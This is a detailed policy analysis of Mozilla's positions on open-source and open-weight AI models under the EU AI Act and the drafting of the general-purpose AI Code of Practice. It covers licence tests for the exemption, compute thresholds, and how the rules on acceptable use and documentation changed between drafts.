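# Mozilla's input on open-weight models in the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

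## The EU rules for general-purpose AI and Mozilla's place in the drafting

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The chapter's duties fall on the provider, which is the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The legal text of each duty is short, and the European Commission and a group of outside experts spent 2024 and 2025 working out what providers would have to do in practice.

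Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, wanted lighter duties for people who release models openly and more public disclosure from everybody, especially about training data. These aims can conflict, because a rule that makes every provider publish more also applies to open-source developers unless it exempts them.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, regardless of its licence or what the provider discloses about its data. An open-source model has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, though people disagree about whether its training data must also be open. The AI Act's exemption depends on the licence, so a company that publishes its weights under restrictive terms does not qualify.

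### Four duties and an exemption

Article 53(1) of the Act places four duties on GPAI providers. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those providers, covered them in a 2024 consultation questionnaire. The Greek digital-rights group Homo Digitalis published the questionnaire with its own answers as *Future-Proof AI Act* (2024).

1. Technical documentation for authorities. The provider keeps a file on the model and hands it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. The minimum contents include the architecture, the number of parameters, the training method and main design choices, the training data, the computing power used and the energy consumed.
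2. Information for downstream developers, meaning those who build the model into their own systems. They need to know what tasks the model is for, how to integrate it, what its licence is and what kind of data went into it. Any acceptable use policy (the provider's list of what users may and may not do) belongs here too, as it does in the file for authorities.
3. A copyright policy. The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for finding and respecting the notices by which rightsholders opt out of text and data mining.
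4. A training-data summary. The provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Providers must publish only the summary. The documentation goes to officials or business customers, and the Act does not require providers to publish their copyright policy. This makes the summary the most valuable of the four for an organisation that wants outsiders to be able to examine AI models.

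Article 53(2) lifts the two documentation duties for models released under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. Article 54(6) adds a smaller exemption, under which open-source providers outside the EU need not appoint a representative inside it. Open Future's *European Commission clarifies conditions for benefiting from exceptions for open-source GPAI models* identifies these two provisions as the ones the Commission set out to interpret in its guidelines. Open-source providers must still have a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

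The exemption does not apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers of these models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack, even if they publish the weights.

### Three texts with different authors and different force

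Three documents fill in the detail, and it is easy to run them together because all three appeared in July 2025.

| Text | Author | Legal force | Subject | How outsiders could comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the AI Office appointed | Voluntary; signatories can use it to show compliance | Documentation, copyright, safety and security | Meetings and surveys on three drafts |
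| Guidelines | European Commission | Not binding; they show how the Commission reads the Act | Who is covered, and who qualifies for the open-source exemption | Consultation from 22 April to 22 May 2025 |
| Template for the training-data summary | AI Office, with adoption by the Commission | The form for a summary that the Act makes compulsory | Public disclosure of training content | The 2024 consultation, then comments from Code participants until 31 January 2025 |

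According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. But following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that anyone who follows it also complies with the law. EU legislators made this explicit a year later in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code through an implementing act.

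The guidelines are not binding either. The European Commission's *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025) opened the consultation on them. The Commission explains in that notice, as reprinted by the European Office of Cyprus, that the guidelines set out how it will interpret and apply the rules it enforces. They probably matter more to a small open-source developer than most of the Code does, because the Commission's view on whether a given licence qualifies for the exemption applies even to developers who decline to sign the Code.

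### Drafting the Code

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), published on 30 July 2024, invited model providers, companies building on their models, other industry bodies, civil society, rightsholders, academics and independent experts to take part. Mozilla could plausibly have applied in more than one of these categories. Applications closed on 25 August. A separate consultation, open to anyone with relevant expertise, ran until 18 September and drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024).

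Participants worked in four groups, each under independent chairs and vice-chairs who also wrote the text. Nuria Oliver, an AI researcher, and Alexander Peukert, a copyright lawyer, led the first group, on transparency and copyright. Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a repost of the Commission's announcements, lists the other three as risk assessment (led by Matthias Samwald), technical risk mitigation (Yoshua Bengio) and internal governance (Marietje Schaake). The transparency and copyright group handled most of what concerned ordinary open-source developers, since the other three dealt with models with systemic risk.

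Each round followed roughly the same pattern. The chairs published a draft, discussed it with the working groups, and collected written comments through an online survey.

- The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. Comments closed two weeks later, and the chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).
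- The second draft followed on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January 2025.
- The third draft came on 11 March 2025, about three weeks later than planned. By then the chairs had arranged the text as two commitments for all GPAI providers, on transparency and copyright, and sixteen more for providers of models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) set a deadline of 30 March for comments.

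The Commission had first expected the final text in April 2025, then in May. It appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties took effect. In a note of thanks republished by the picture-industry association CEPIC, the AI Office counted more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 working group meetings and plenaries, and over 1,600 feedback responses across the three drafts.

Those participants did not all have the same access. Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs as well as seats in the plenary, because the Code was addressed mainly to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the process through interviews and lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules on advanced AI (Euronews, 2025). The Commission promised to share the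 minutes of the providers' workshops with the whole plenary, and in the third round the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and downstream industry. The providers' extra access is not in dispute, but its effect on the text is harder to establish from outside.

The template for the training-data summary was developed separately from the Code. The 2024 consultation had a section on it, and the AI Office later showed Code participants a preliminary structure, as described in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The survey on the first draft of the Code excluded the subject.

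### When the duties and the powers begin

The GPAI duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

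Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of models released on or after 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, although nobody could yet fine them. The AI Office used the period before fines were possible for what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, at least with the providers of the most advanced models.

The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before enforcement was due to start. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028. The GPAI dates are unchanged in the amended articles, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. The regulation also left Article 53 and its exemption unchanged.

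### Mozilla and the evidence that it took part

Members of Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, founded Mozilla in 1998 as a free software community. The non-profit Mozilla Foundation and its tax-paying subsidiary, the Mozilla Corporation, support the community, according to *Mozilla* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The Foundation owns all of the Corporation, which dates from 2005 and coordinates the development of Firefox. Mozilla's claim to speak on open source rests on its history of both making software under open licences and campaigning for them. In *CMA Consultation on Digital Markets Competition Regime Guidance* (2024), a submission to the British competition authority, Mozilla calls itself a "public benefit organisation and open source community".

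The Mozilla Foundation handles Mozilla's AI policy work, under Maximilian Gahntz. Mozilla's *Maximilian Gahntz*, a page of his blog posts that includes one on openness in the AI Act, gives his title as AI Policy Lead. He was also the only lobbyist the Foundation named in the German parliament's lobby register in April 2025. That entry, the German Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists staffing of a tenth of one full-time post and spending of between €80,001 and €90,000 for 2024. The only legislative project it lists is the effective national implementation of the AI Act. The register covers contacts with the Bundestag and the German government, so it cannot show whether Mozilla dealt with the AI Office.

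The best evidence on Mozilla's role in Brussels is its own August 2025 post, *The EU's AI Act at One Year*. Mozilla writes there that it had long supported rules for GPAI providers, so that due diligence would not fall entirely on smaller developers further down the chain, and that it had advocated proportionate treatment of open-source developers. It makes a more specific claim about the template, writing that the final version "does in parts mirror recommendations made by Mozilla", which built on a year of work with Open Future. Mozilla had also just published a guide with the Linux Foundation and Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to help open-source developers work out which duties apply to them. The guide came after the Code and the guidelines, so it is not evidence that Mozilla influenced either.

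In the post, Mozilla does not mention attending the plenary, joining a working group, or commenting on a draft of the Code or on the guidelines. This is only weak evidence that it did none of these things, since a short anniversary post would not necessarily list them. The Commission linked to a list of the organisations eligible to take part in the drafting, but Mozilla's presence on it is unconfirmed. Searches found no Mozilla entry in the EU Transparency Register, where lobbyists declare their dealings with the EU institutions, and no record of a meeting with the AI Office, though either could still exist.

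There is no known Mozilla submission on any of the three drafts or to the guidelines consultation.

The way the AI Office collected comments explains part of this gap. On the first draft, it accepted one survey answer per organisation and promised to keep the answers confidential. For the 2024 consultation, it reserved the right to publish contributions, but said it would report the results only in aggregate and would not quote respondents directly. Mozilla could therefore have submitted one of the 430 responses without any public record of it. The Commission's survey page for the guidelines consultation, *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models*, shows no responses from anyone.

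Confidentiality does not fully explain the lack of published comments from Mozilla. The trade association ACT (2024) published its completed survey on the first draft, and Homo Digitalis published its consultation answers. If Mozilla filed comments, it could probably have done the same. The public record does not show whether Mozilla filed comments without publishing them, worked through partners such as Open Future, or focused on the template and left the Code to others.

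Evidence of Mozilla's requests therefore has to come from what it published under its own name or signed jointly with others. Open Future and Hugging Face had their own positions on the same rules, and their comments on the drafts do not show what Mozilla asked for, even where the organisations worked together.

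## Lighter duties for open-source models

Mozilla worked out its position on open-source AI in 2022 and 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act and before work on the Code began. Its texts from those years are the fullest public record of what it wanted for open-source developers.

### Mozilla's case for scaled duties

The Commission's original draft of the Act had no specific provisions for general-purpose models. Mozilla's policy brief *How the EU can take on the challenge posed by general-purpose AI* (November 2022) describes how, under that draft, a company that adapted another developer's model for a high-risk use would have taken on all the duties of a provider, while the laboratory that trained the model could have escaped them.

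Mozilla illustrated the problem with a hypothetical recruiter, company A, which fine-tunes company B's model to summarise job applicants' writing samples. Company A cannot document company B's training data because it has never seen it, and company B cannot test the model for a use it doesn't know about. Mozilla wanted each company to take on the duties it could meet. Company B would be responsible for the model's design and original training, and company A for human oversight and testing under realistic conditions.

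Drafts from the Czech presidency of the Council and from Parliament's legal affairs committee would have imposed every provider duty on anyone who published an open model, including volunteer projects. Mozilla expected researchers and open-source communities to publish less as a result, which would leave more AI research to large companies. It proposed excluding models released open source "and not as a commercial service", provided downstream developers received the information they needed to comply.

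The proposal rests mainly on disclosure. Anyone who can download a model can test it, whereas a customer who uses a model through a company's servers has to trust the company's description. This argument is convincing for the weights but less so for training data, since an open release may reveal nothing about it. Mozilla's condition partly addresses that gap. Mozilla also argued that many open-source developers have few resources for compliance, which is true of community projects but not of Meta.

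Mozilla did want rules for GPAI models. Mozilla's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI*, the post that launched the brief, says that such systems "shouldn't be exempted" from the Act. In 2023 Gahntz, Mozilla's AI policy lead, co-led a group of AI experts who argued that the Act should cover GPAI throughout its life cycle and should not exempt the original developers. Mozilla's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* reports 57 further signatories.

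In Mozilla's *The AI Act and Foundation Models*, a letter of 10 August 2023 to the Parliament's negotiators, Gahntz asked them not to bargain away the duties of original developers or let those developers escape responsibility with a boilerplate disclaimer against high-risk use. He also asked for proportionate duties for open-source developers. According to a footnote, Mozilla had small, community-driven projects in mind and did not want an exemption for its own commercial activities.

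These demands are in tension because someone who publishes an open model is also an original developer. If that person is exempted from a duty, it falls to somebody downstream or to nobody. Mozilla argued in *Openness and AI*, a 2023 post for EU legislators, that openness makes the downstream work easier. Other developers can test a model themselves if they have its weights, and check the quality of the training data if the datasets are open.

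The post is also more specific than the 2022 brief about who should benefit:

- **Licence.** Only licences in line with the definition of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the usual standard for open-source software, should qualify. Licences that restrict how people may use a model would not. Mozilla's example was the "open RAIL" family of responsible-AI licences. If legislators wanted to favour these, it wrote, they should do so explicitly and leave the conventional meaning of "open source" alone.
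- **Components.** The law should name the minimum set of things a developer has to release. Mozilla's indicative list was models, weights and training data.
- **Commercial use.** The law should say when a project becomes commercial, with revenue as one criterion. Mozilla pointed to the debate on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, where a threshold of 10 to 20 million or more was under discussion, and wanted room for judgement in difficult cases.

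Mozilla's position shifted somewhat between 2022, when it wanted non-commercial open releases fully exempt from the scheme, and 2023, when it asked for proportionate duties. It had also noticed that commercial and non-commercial releases were hard to separate, since well-funded companies had built some of the most widely used open models. Mozilla endorsed Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a coalition paper that made a similar case, though the paper's detailed proposals are the coalition's own.

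### What the guidelines adopted

The Act as passed contains a partial exemption, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a developer qualifies. Drawing on the Act's recitals, the Commission justifies the exemption on the grounds that open models help research and innovation and that their release already provides a high level of transparency. The second reason is close to Mozilla's disclosure argument. The Commission does not give developers' resources as a reason, and they matter little in the test for the exemption, so a multinational that releases a model under a permissive licence gets the same relief as a volunteer project.

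A licence that withholds any of the rights to access, use, modify or redistribute the model does not qualify. The Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to research or non-commercial purposes, banning redistribution, and requiring another licence once the number of users passes a threshold. A licence may still require users to credit the author and to share modified versions on comparable terms.

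So far this is roughly what Mozilla asked for in 2023. But the Commission also allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The restrictions must be proportionate and based on objective, non-discriminatory criteria. This departs from Mozilla's request because a licence can restrict some uses and still legally count as "free and open-source". It is also hard to reconcile with an earlier passage of the guidelines, which permits no restrictions on use beyond attribution and share-alike terms. A narrow ban, such as one on weapons development, would probably be allowed and a company's general list of unwelcome uses probably would not, but the Commission gives no example of a licence that qualifies.

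The usage information a developer publishes with the weights and architecture must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into other systems. The Act's list of what must be public does not include training data, and the Commission could not have added it through guidelines.

Finally, the provider may not monetise the model. The Commission reads this more broadly than charging a price:

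| Loses the exemption | Keeps the exemption |
|---|---|
| Free for academics, paid for commercial users or above a certain scale | Optional paid services alongside a freely usable model |
| Compulsory purchase of support, training or maintenance | Optional paid support |
| Access only through the provider's own platform, with fees or advertising | Premium versions, extensions or plug-ins, if the open model remains free |
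| Collection of personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for security | Transactions between microenterprises |

The Commission did not adopt Mozilla's revenue threshold. It considers how the provider offers the model, not how much the provider earns, except in the rule on microenterprises. At least for the exemption, developers therefore don't have to argue about what counts as a commercial project. This approach does less for the small projects that Mozilla wanted to protect.

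### An 8-billion-parameter model under two licences

A developer must first determine whether its model is a GPAI model. The Commission's indicator is training compute above 10^23 operations, combined with the ability to generate text or speech, or to generate images or video from text. In his 2023 letter, Gahntz criticised a draft definition for focusing on "broad data" and neglecting model size and compute. The Commission chose compute for a related reason: it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure.

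For many large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens, the fragments of text that the model processes. The factor of 6 comes from the roughly two operations per parameter that each token needs on the forward pass through the network, plus about four on the backward pass that adjusts the parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

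C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23

This is about seven times the 10^23 indicator, so a general language model of this kind is very likely a GPAI model. It is also about one-fourteenth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. The developer would have to train the same model on about 208 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, and an error of that size would not change either result.

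Parameter count alone is an unreliable guide to whether a model exceeds the indicator. The Commission's examples include a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that falls below it, at 7.5 × 10^22 floating-point operations, and one with only 600 million that exceeds it because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. The indicator is not conclusive either, because a model that can only transcribe speech is not a GPAI model, however much compute was used to train it.

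If the provider places the 8-billion-parameter model on the EU market and anyone can download the weights free of charge, the provider's duties depend on the licence.

| Duty | Fully open licence, all conditions met | Restricted open-weight licence |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Documentation for downstream developers | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
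| Public training-data summary | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is based outside it | No | Yes |
| Systemic-risk duties | No | No |

The exemption saves open-source developers a modest amount of work, since they must publish architecture and usage information to qualify. They mostly avoid preparing the formal file on training, testing and energy use. That file has become more pressing for other providers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent GPAI providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

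People who fine-tune the model are mostly unaffected. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant, and its indicator is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For this model, a third is 2.4 × 10^23 operations, or about 5 trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens uses 1/15,000 of the original compute.

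The threshold drops to a third of 10^23 if the modifier does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it. For this model, that is roughly 700 billion tokens. This is still far more than most fine-tuning involves, and the Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. Modifiers who do exceed the threshold have to document only their own changes and data. This is close to what Mozilla wanted in 2022, when it objected to rules that would give anyone who adapted a model a provider's full responsibilities. Companies that build high-risk systems still have separate duties for those systems.

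The figures have not changed since. *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, still lists the 10^23 indicator and the open-source exemption as current.

### The developer guide and the 2025 letter

In August 2025, Mozilla announced a guide for open-source developers that presents these rules as a sequence of questions. It was written by Osborne, Gahntz and colleagues (2025, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*), who are researchers at Hugging Face, the Mozilla Foundation and the Linux Foundation. The guide's page is Hugging Face's *eu-ai-act-os-guide-gpai*. The researchers state that the views are their own and do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations, so the guide is weaker evidence of Mozilla's position than the letters and briefs.

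They expect common permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and MIT to qualify. They give OLMo 2 as an example of a partly exempt model and Llama 3-8B as an example of a GPAI model without the exemption. Llama 3-8B is Meta's model of the same size as the one in the calculation above. They also note that the Commission rules out use restrictions in one paragraph and allows some of them in the next.

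The guide is most useful on whether the Act applies to a model in the first place, a question that comes before the exemption. The Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, and excludes those developed solely for scientific research. Osborne and colleagues call the limits of commercial activity a somewhat open question. They look to the Commission's general handbook on product rules, which says that occasional supplies by hobbyists and charities should not normally count, and to the Cyber Resilience Act, which says much the same of open-source software that its maker does not monetise. If the AI Office follows this reading, many of the projects Mozilla worried about have no duties under the Act, and the exemption matters mainly to companies and larger non-profits.

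The guide draws on the Code to list what a copyright policy involves for open-source providers who are covered. They honour opt-outs, take reasonable measures to stop the model reproducing protected training material, and name a contact for complaints.

By November 2025 Mozilla had turned to seeking public-sector support for open-source AI. It coordinated an open letter to Emmanuel Macron, Friedrich Merz and Ursula von der Leyen ahead of a summit on European digital sovereignty. Open Future's *Open letter calls for EU to use open source AI* reports more than 40 co-signatories. The letter, which the Open Source Initiative published as *Open letter* (2025), makes five requests: public procurement that gives open source a fair chance, dedicated funding, access to publicly funded computing, access to public data, and training and support for users. None of them would change the AI Act or widen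 the exemption. The signatories included Mistral AI, Hugging Face and Open Future, and organisations that disagree about the obligations of open-model developers could all support a request for access to computing.

### Objections to the exemption

The licence test settled a dispute over Meta's Llama models, at least on the Commission's reading. The OSI had already published a post saying that Llama 2's licence was not open source. In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament cited that post in *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement*, a letter to the Commission that the OSI hosts. One signatory was Brando Benifei, to whom Gahntz had addressed his letter two years earlier. The signatories complained that Meta barred developers from using Llama to train other AI systems and required highly successful developers to negotiate a special licence. The guidelines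 do not name Llama, but the Commission's list of disqualifying terms includes user thresholds of this kind.

Some in industry agreed. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an unsigned set of industry comments in the German lobby register, asked the Commission to confirm that OSI-approved licences qualify and that the Llama 4 and RAIL licences do not. Because safety terms are allowed, the status of RAIL licences is less certain than either group wanted.

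The members of Parliament also objected that the exemption does not require open datasets, and so rewards companies that withhold information on training data. They argued that without this information, smaller developers cannot judge a model's risks of bias, copyright infringement or breach of data-protection law. The Commission responds that open-source providers must still publish a summary of their training data and keep a copyright policy, because an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the data. This only partly answers the objection, since nobody can audit a dataset from a summary. But under a stricter rule, developers who cannot lawfully republish their training data would lose the exemption however open they were otherwise. Mozilla's joint work with Open Future focused on the summary, where any improvement would also apply to closed models.

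The meaning of "open source AI" is also unsettled, according to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), which recommends using the OSI's definition as a minimum for public funding while rewarding greater openness.

The same industry commenters wanted a narrower test for monetisation. They argued that only revenue the original provider earns outside the terms of the open-source licence should count, which would exclude paid hosting or fine-tuning that the licence permits. The final guidelines partly adopt this approach. A company can sell optional services as long as the model itself remains free to obtain and use, but it cannot make its own paid platform the only means of access, or charge commercial users while academics pay nothing. This seems a sensible limit, because the forbidden arrangements deny some users the free access on which the exemption depends. The rule on personal data is harsher,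 since a provider can lose the exemption without earning anything.

No part of the exemption applies to models with systemic risk, for safety reasons. The Act defines systemic risks as risks specific to the most capable models, with effects on public health, security or society that can spread at scale through the products built on them. Openness justifies less paperwork because it supplies much of the same information, but it does not show whether a model is dangerous, and a provider cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded. The Commission also will not remove a model from the systemic-risk class just because its provider has added safeguards.

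Mozilla's 2022 proposal had no such ceiling, although in 2023 Mozilla called for robust safeguards on foundation models generally. Its best counterargument is that open release lets independent researchers study a model's safety. But they can start only after the weights are published, so their work cannot replace an assessment before release.

The industry commenters called the ceiling of 10^25 operations too blunt and asked for 10^26. The Commission can change the figure only through a separate legal act, and the guidelines left it unchanged. Providers of models above the ceiling can still argue that their models fall short of the most advanced ones. Osborne and colleagues suggest this route for very large research models. When they wrote in August 2025, they knew of no open-source model with systemic risk.

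## Use restrictions and documentation in the drafts of the Code

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepted that a licence could contain narrow safety restrictions and still count as open source. The experts drafting the Code had spent the previous months considering whether providers must restrict how people use their models at all.

### Acceptable use policies and the ban on infringing uses

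The first draft required a provider's documentation to cover its acceptable use policy and any restricted or prohibited tasks, according to *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*, a summary by the law firm RPC. The chairs were more specific in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where an appendix listed ten "essential elements" of an acceptable use policy, including forbidden actions, criteria for suspending users and closing their accounts, and users' acknowledgement that they had read and accepted the policy. Measure 2.10 in the copyright part committed signatories to prohibiting copyright-infringing uses in their policy, terms and conditions or similar documents.

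The ban on infringing uses affected more open-source developers than the policy requirement did. The ban was in the copyright part, which applied to every GPAI model. The documentation part of the second draft already exempted open models that met the conditions of Article 53(2), so only open models that had systemic risk or otherwise failed those conditions needed a policy with the ten elements.

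An open-source licence cannot ban infringing uses of a model because rule 6 of the Open Source Definition, "No Discrimination Against Fields of Endeavor", requires a licence to leave people free to use the work for any purpose. Infringement is already illegal, but a ban in the licence would also make lawful behaviour a condition of permission to use the model, so the developer could withdraw that permission from someone who breached the condition. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU’s new AI rules*, developers would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source.

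The OSI also argued that the restrictions "can't actually be enforced", because a downstream user could remove them or ignore the policy. The ten elements suit a company that runs its model on its own servers, where it can see requests and close accounts. It can do neither when people run downloaded weights themselves. The OSI's claim is slightly too strong, since a developer who learns of a breach could still go to court, which may deter an established company but probably not an anonymous user.

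### The letter to the chairs and the third draft

The OSI had applied to join the drafting in August 2024 and raised its objection in the first round of feedback. It saw no improvement in the second draft, then "teamed up with like-minded organizations" to write to the chairs. The third draft removed both problems.

The OSI does not name the organisations that joined it. A brief search found neither the letter nor a list of signatories, so there is no basis for attributing the letter to Mozilla. Mozilla argued in 2023 that licences restricting use should not count as open source. That position is consistent with the letter's argument but does not show that Mozilla signed it.

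The transparency section of *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver and Bommasani) let providers state that they had no acceptable use policy. Providers could also enter "N/A" for intended or prohibited uses if naming them was incompatible with the licence. The copyright section (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) kept the ban on infringing uses but exempted models released under a free and open-source licence.

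| Version | Acceptable use policy | Copyright-infringing uses |
|---|---|---|
| Second draft | Policy with ten essential elements, unless the model is exempt under Article 53(2) | All providers prohibit them |
| Third draft | Link to a policy, or a statement that none exists | Providers prohibit them, except for open-source models |
| Final Code | Same as the third draft | Providers prohibit them; for open-source models, they alert users that such uses are prohibited |

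OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025) identifies the same two problems and the same two fixes. The sequence of events suggests that the letter helped, but the chairs might have made the changes without it. They had warned in the second draft that unchanged passages were not necessarily permanent and that they might not have got to them yet. They had also written that commitments, at least those on systemic risk, might need adapting for providers who release their weights.

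### What survived in the final text

The final version keeps the exemption but adds a small duty. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) requires open-source providers to "alert users to the prohibition of copyright infringing uses of the model". The alert goes in the documentation, and the licence does not change. William Fry's *EU publishes final draft of general purpose AI code of practice*, another law firm's commentary, calls this a "small but meaningful new obligation". *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), by the copyright campaign group COMMUNIA, treats it as a continuation of the third draft's improvements.

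COMMUNIA's reading seems closer to the practical effect. A developer can comply by adding a sentence to the page that accompanies the model. Rightsholders can still pursue a user who infringes under copyright law, and lose only any extra protection a contractual ban would have given them.

Open-source providers who sign are still bound by the other half of the measure, which became stricter. The second draft called for best efforts to prevent overfitting, where a model fits its training material so closely that it reproduces parts of it, and the third called for reasonable efforts against memorisation. The final text requires "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" to stop the model reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. A company that hosts its own model can filter the output, but anyone running downloaded weights can switch the filter off. Open developers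 will therefore mostly have to rely on preparing the training data and changing the model itself.

The European Commission lists several developers of open models among the Code's signatories, including Mistral AI, LINAGORA and Pleias. Open release is evidently compatible with the final version, but their signing doesn't show that the earlier wording would have kept them out.

### Who receives the documentation

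The second draft set out the documentation duties in a long table. The third draft replaced the table with the Model Documentation Form, which marks who receives each item. In the final Code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) kept the form but made its use optional, as long as the provider records the same information.

Providers give downstream developers the documentation intended for them without waiting for a request. If a developer needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the provider normally has 14 days to answer. The AI Office must request the documentation intended for it, stating a legal basis and a purpose, and may request only what is strictly necessary for its task. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office. Everyone who receives information must keep trade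 secrets confidential.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* divides up the main items as follows:

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy, if there is one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | Range | Range |
| Broad categories of data source, and how the provider processed the data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
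| How the provider obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures against illegal content and bias in the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computation used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Energy used for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

If the model with 8 billion parameters from the earlier calculation were released under a restricted licence, the AI Office could learn that training took 7.2 × 10^23 operations. A company building on the model would learn from the form only that it has between 5 and 15 billion parameters, and nothing about the computation used to train it. Withholding the exact size of an open-weight model is pointless, because anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters. The restrictions on data and energy matter more, because the weights do not reveal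 either.

The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some or all of this information.

### Whether the drafters cut too much

Two days after the third draft appeared, Hugging Face complained that general transparency commitments were "severely diminished". In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face welcomed the relief from documentation duties for open-source models without systemic risk, because it had considered those duties partly redundant. But it objected that other providers now had to tell downstream developers less. It wanted those developers to know about the composition of the training data, energy use, measures against personal or prohibited data, and specific evaluations, so that they could judge where a model was safe to use. Details of the training data would also help them check whether a model had already seen their test material.

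The complaint is largely correct about training data. Under the second draft, downstream developers would have received a general description of the data and the period in which it was collected. In the final form, they get the types of data, broad categories of source and an account of how the data was processed. The rest of the comparison is less accurate, because the second draft's table already reserved energy use, test results and measures against harmful data for the authorities.

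What the authorities receive also shrank between the second draft and the final form. The providers no longer have to list:

- the organisations that manage the people who create or label training data
- the share of the data that came from each type of source
- the location of the training hardware and the associated emissions
- the model's tests and their results.

The argument for cuts is that the early drafts went beyond the Act. The providers' survey answers were confidential, but the law firm Freshfields wrote in its overview, *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, that the first draft introduced "new obligations not included in the AI Act".

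This is a good argument for some of the deletions. For example, the Act requires a model's energy consumption, and the second draft added emissions, the energy mix and the owner of the hardware. The Act also requires the acceptable use policies that apply to a model, but doesn't list ten things a policy must contain. The argument doesn't cover test results, however. Article 53(1)(a) expressly requires documentation of the testing process and "the results of its evaluation", and the final form has no row for either. The safety chapter covers evaluations only for models with systemic risk.

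The rules on public disclosure of copyright compliance changed similarly. The second draft required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the third draft and the final Code only encourage it. COMMUNIA calls the result a missed opportunity and writes that the final Code left behind all public disclosure commitments. This overlooks the final Code's commitment to inform rightsholders about web crawlers and opt-outs by "making public such information". The third draft had mentioned publication only as an example of how to do this.

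### Open-weight models in the safety chapter

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to open models with systemic risk, but several of its measures vary with how a provider distributes its model.

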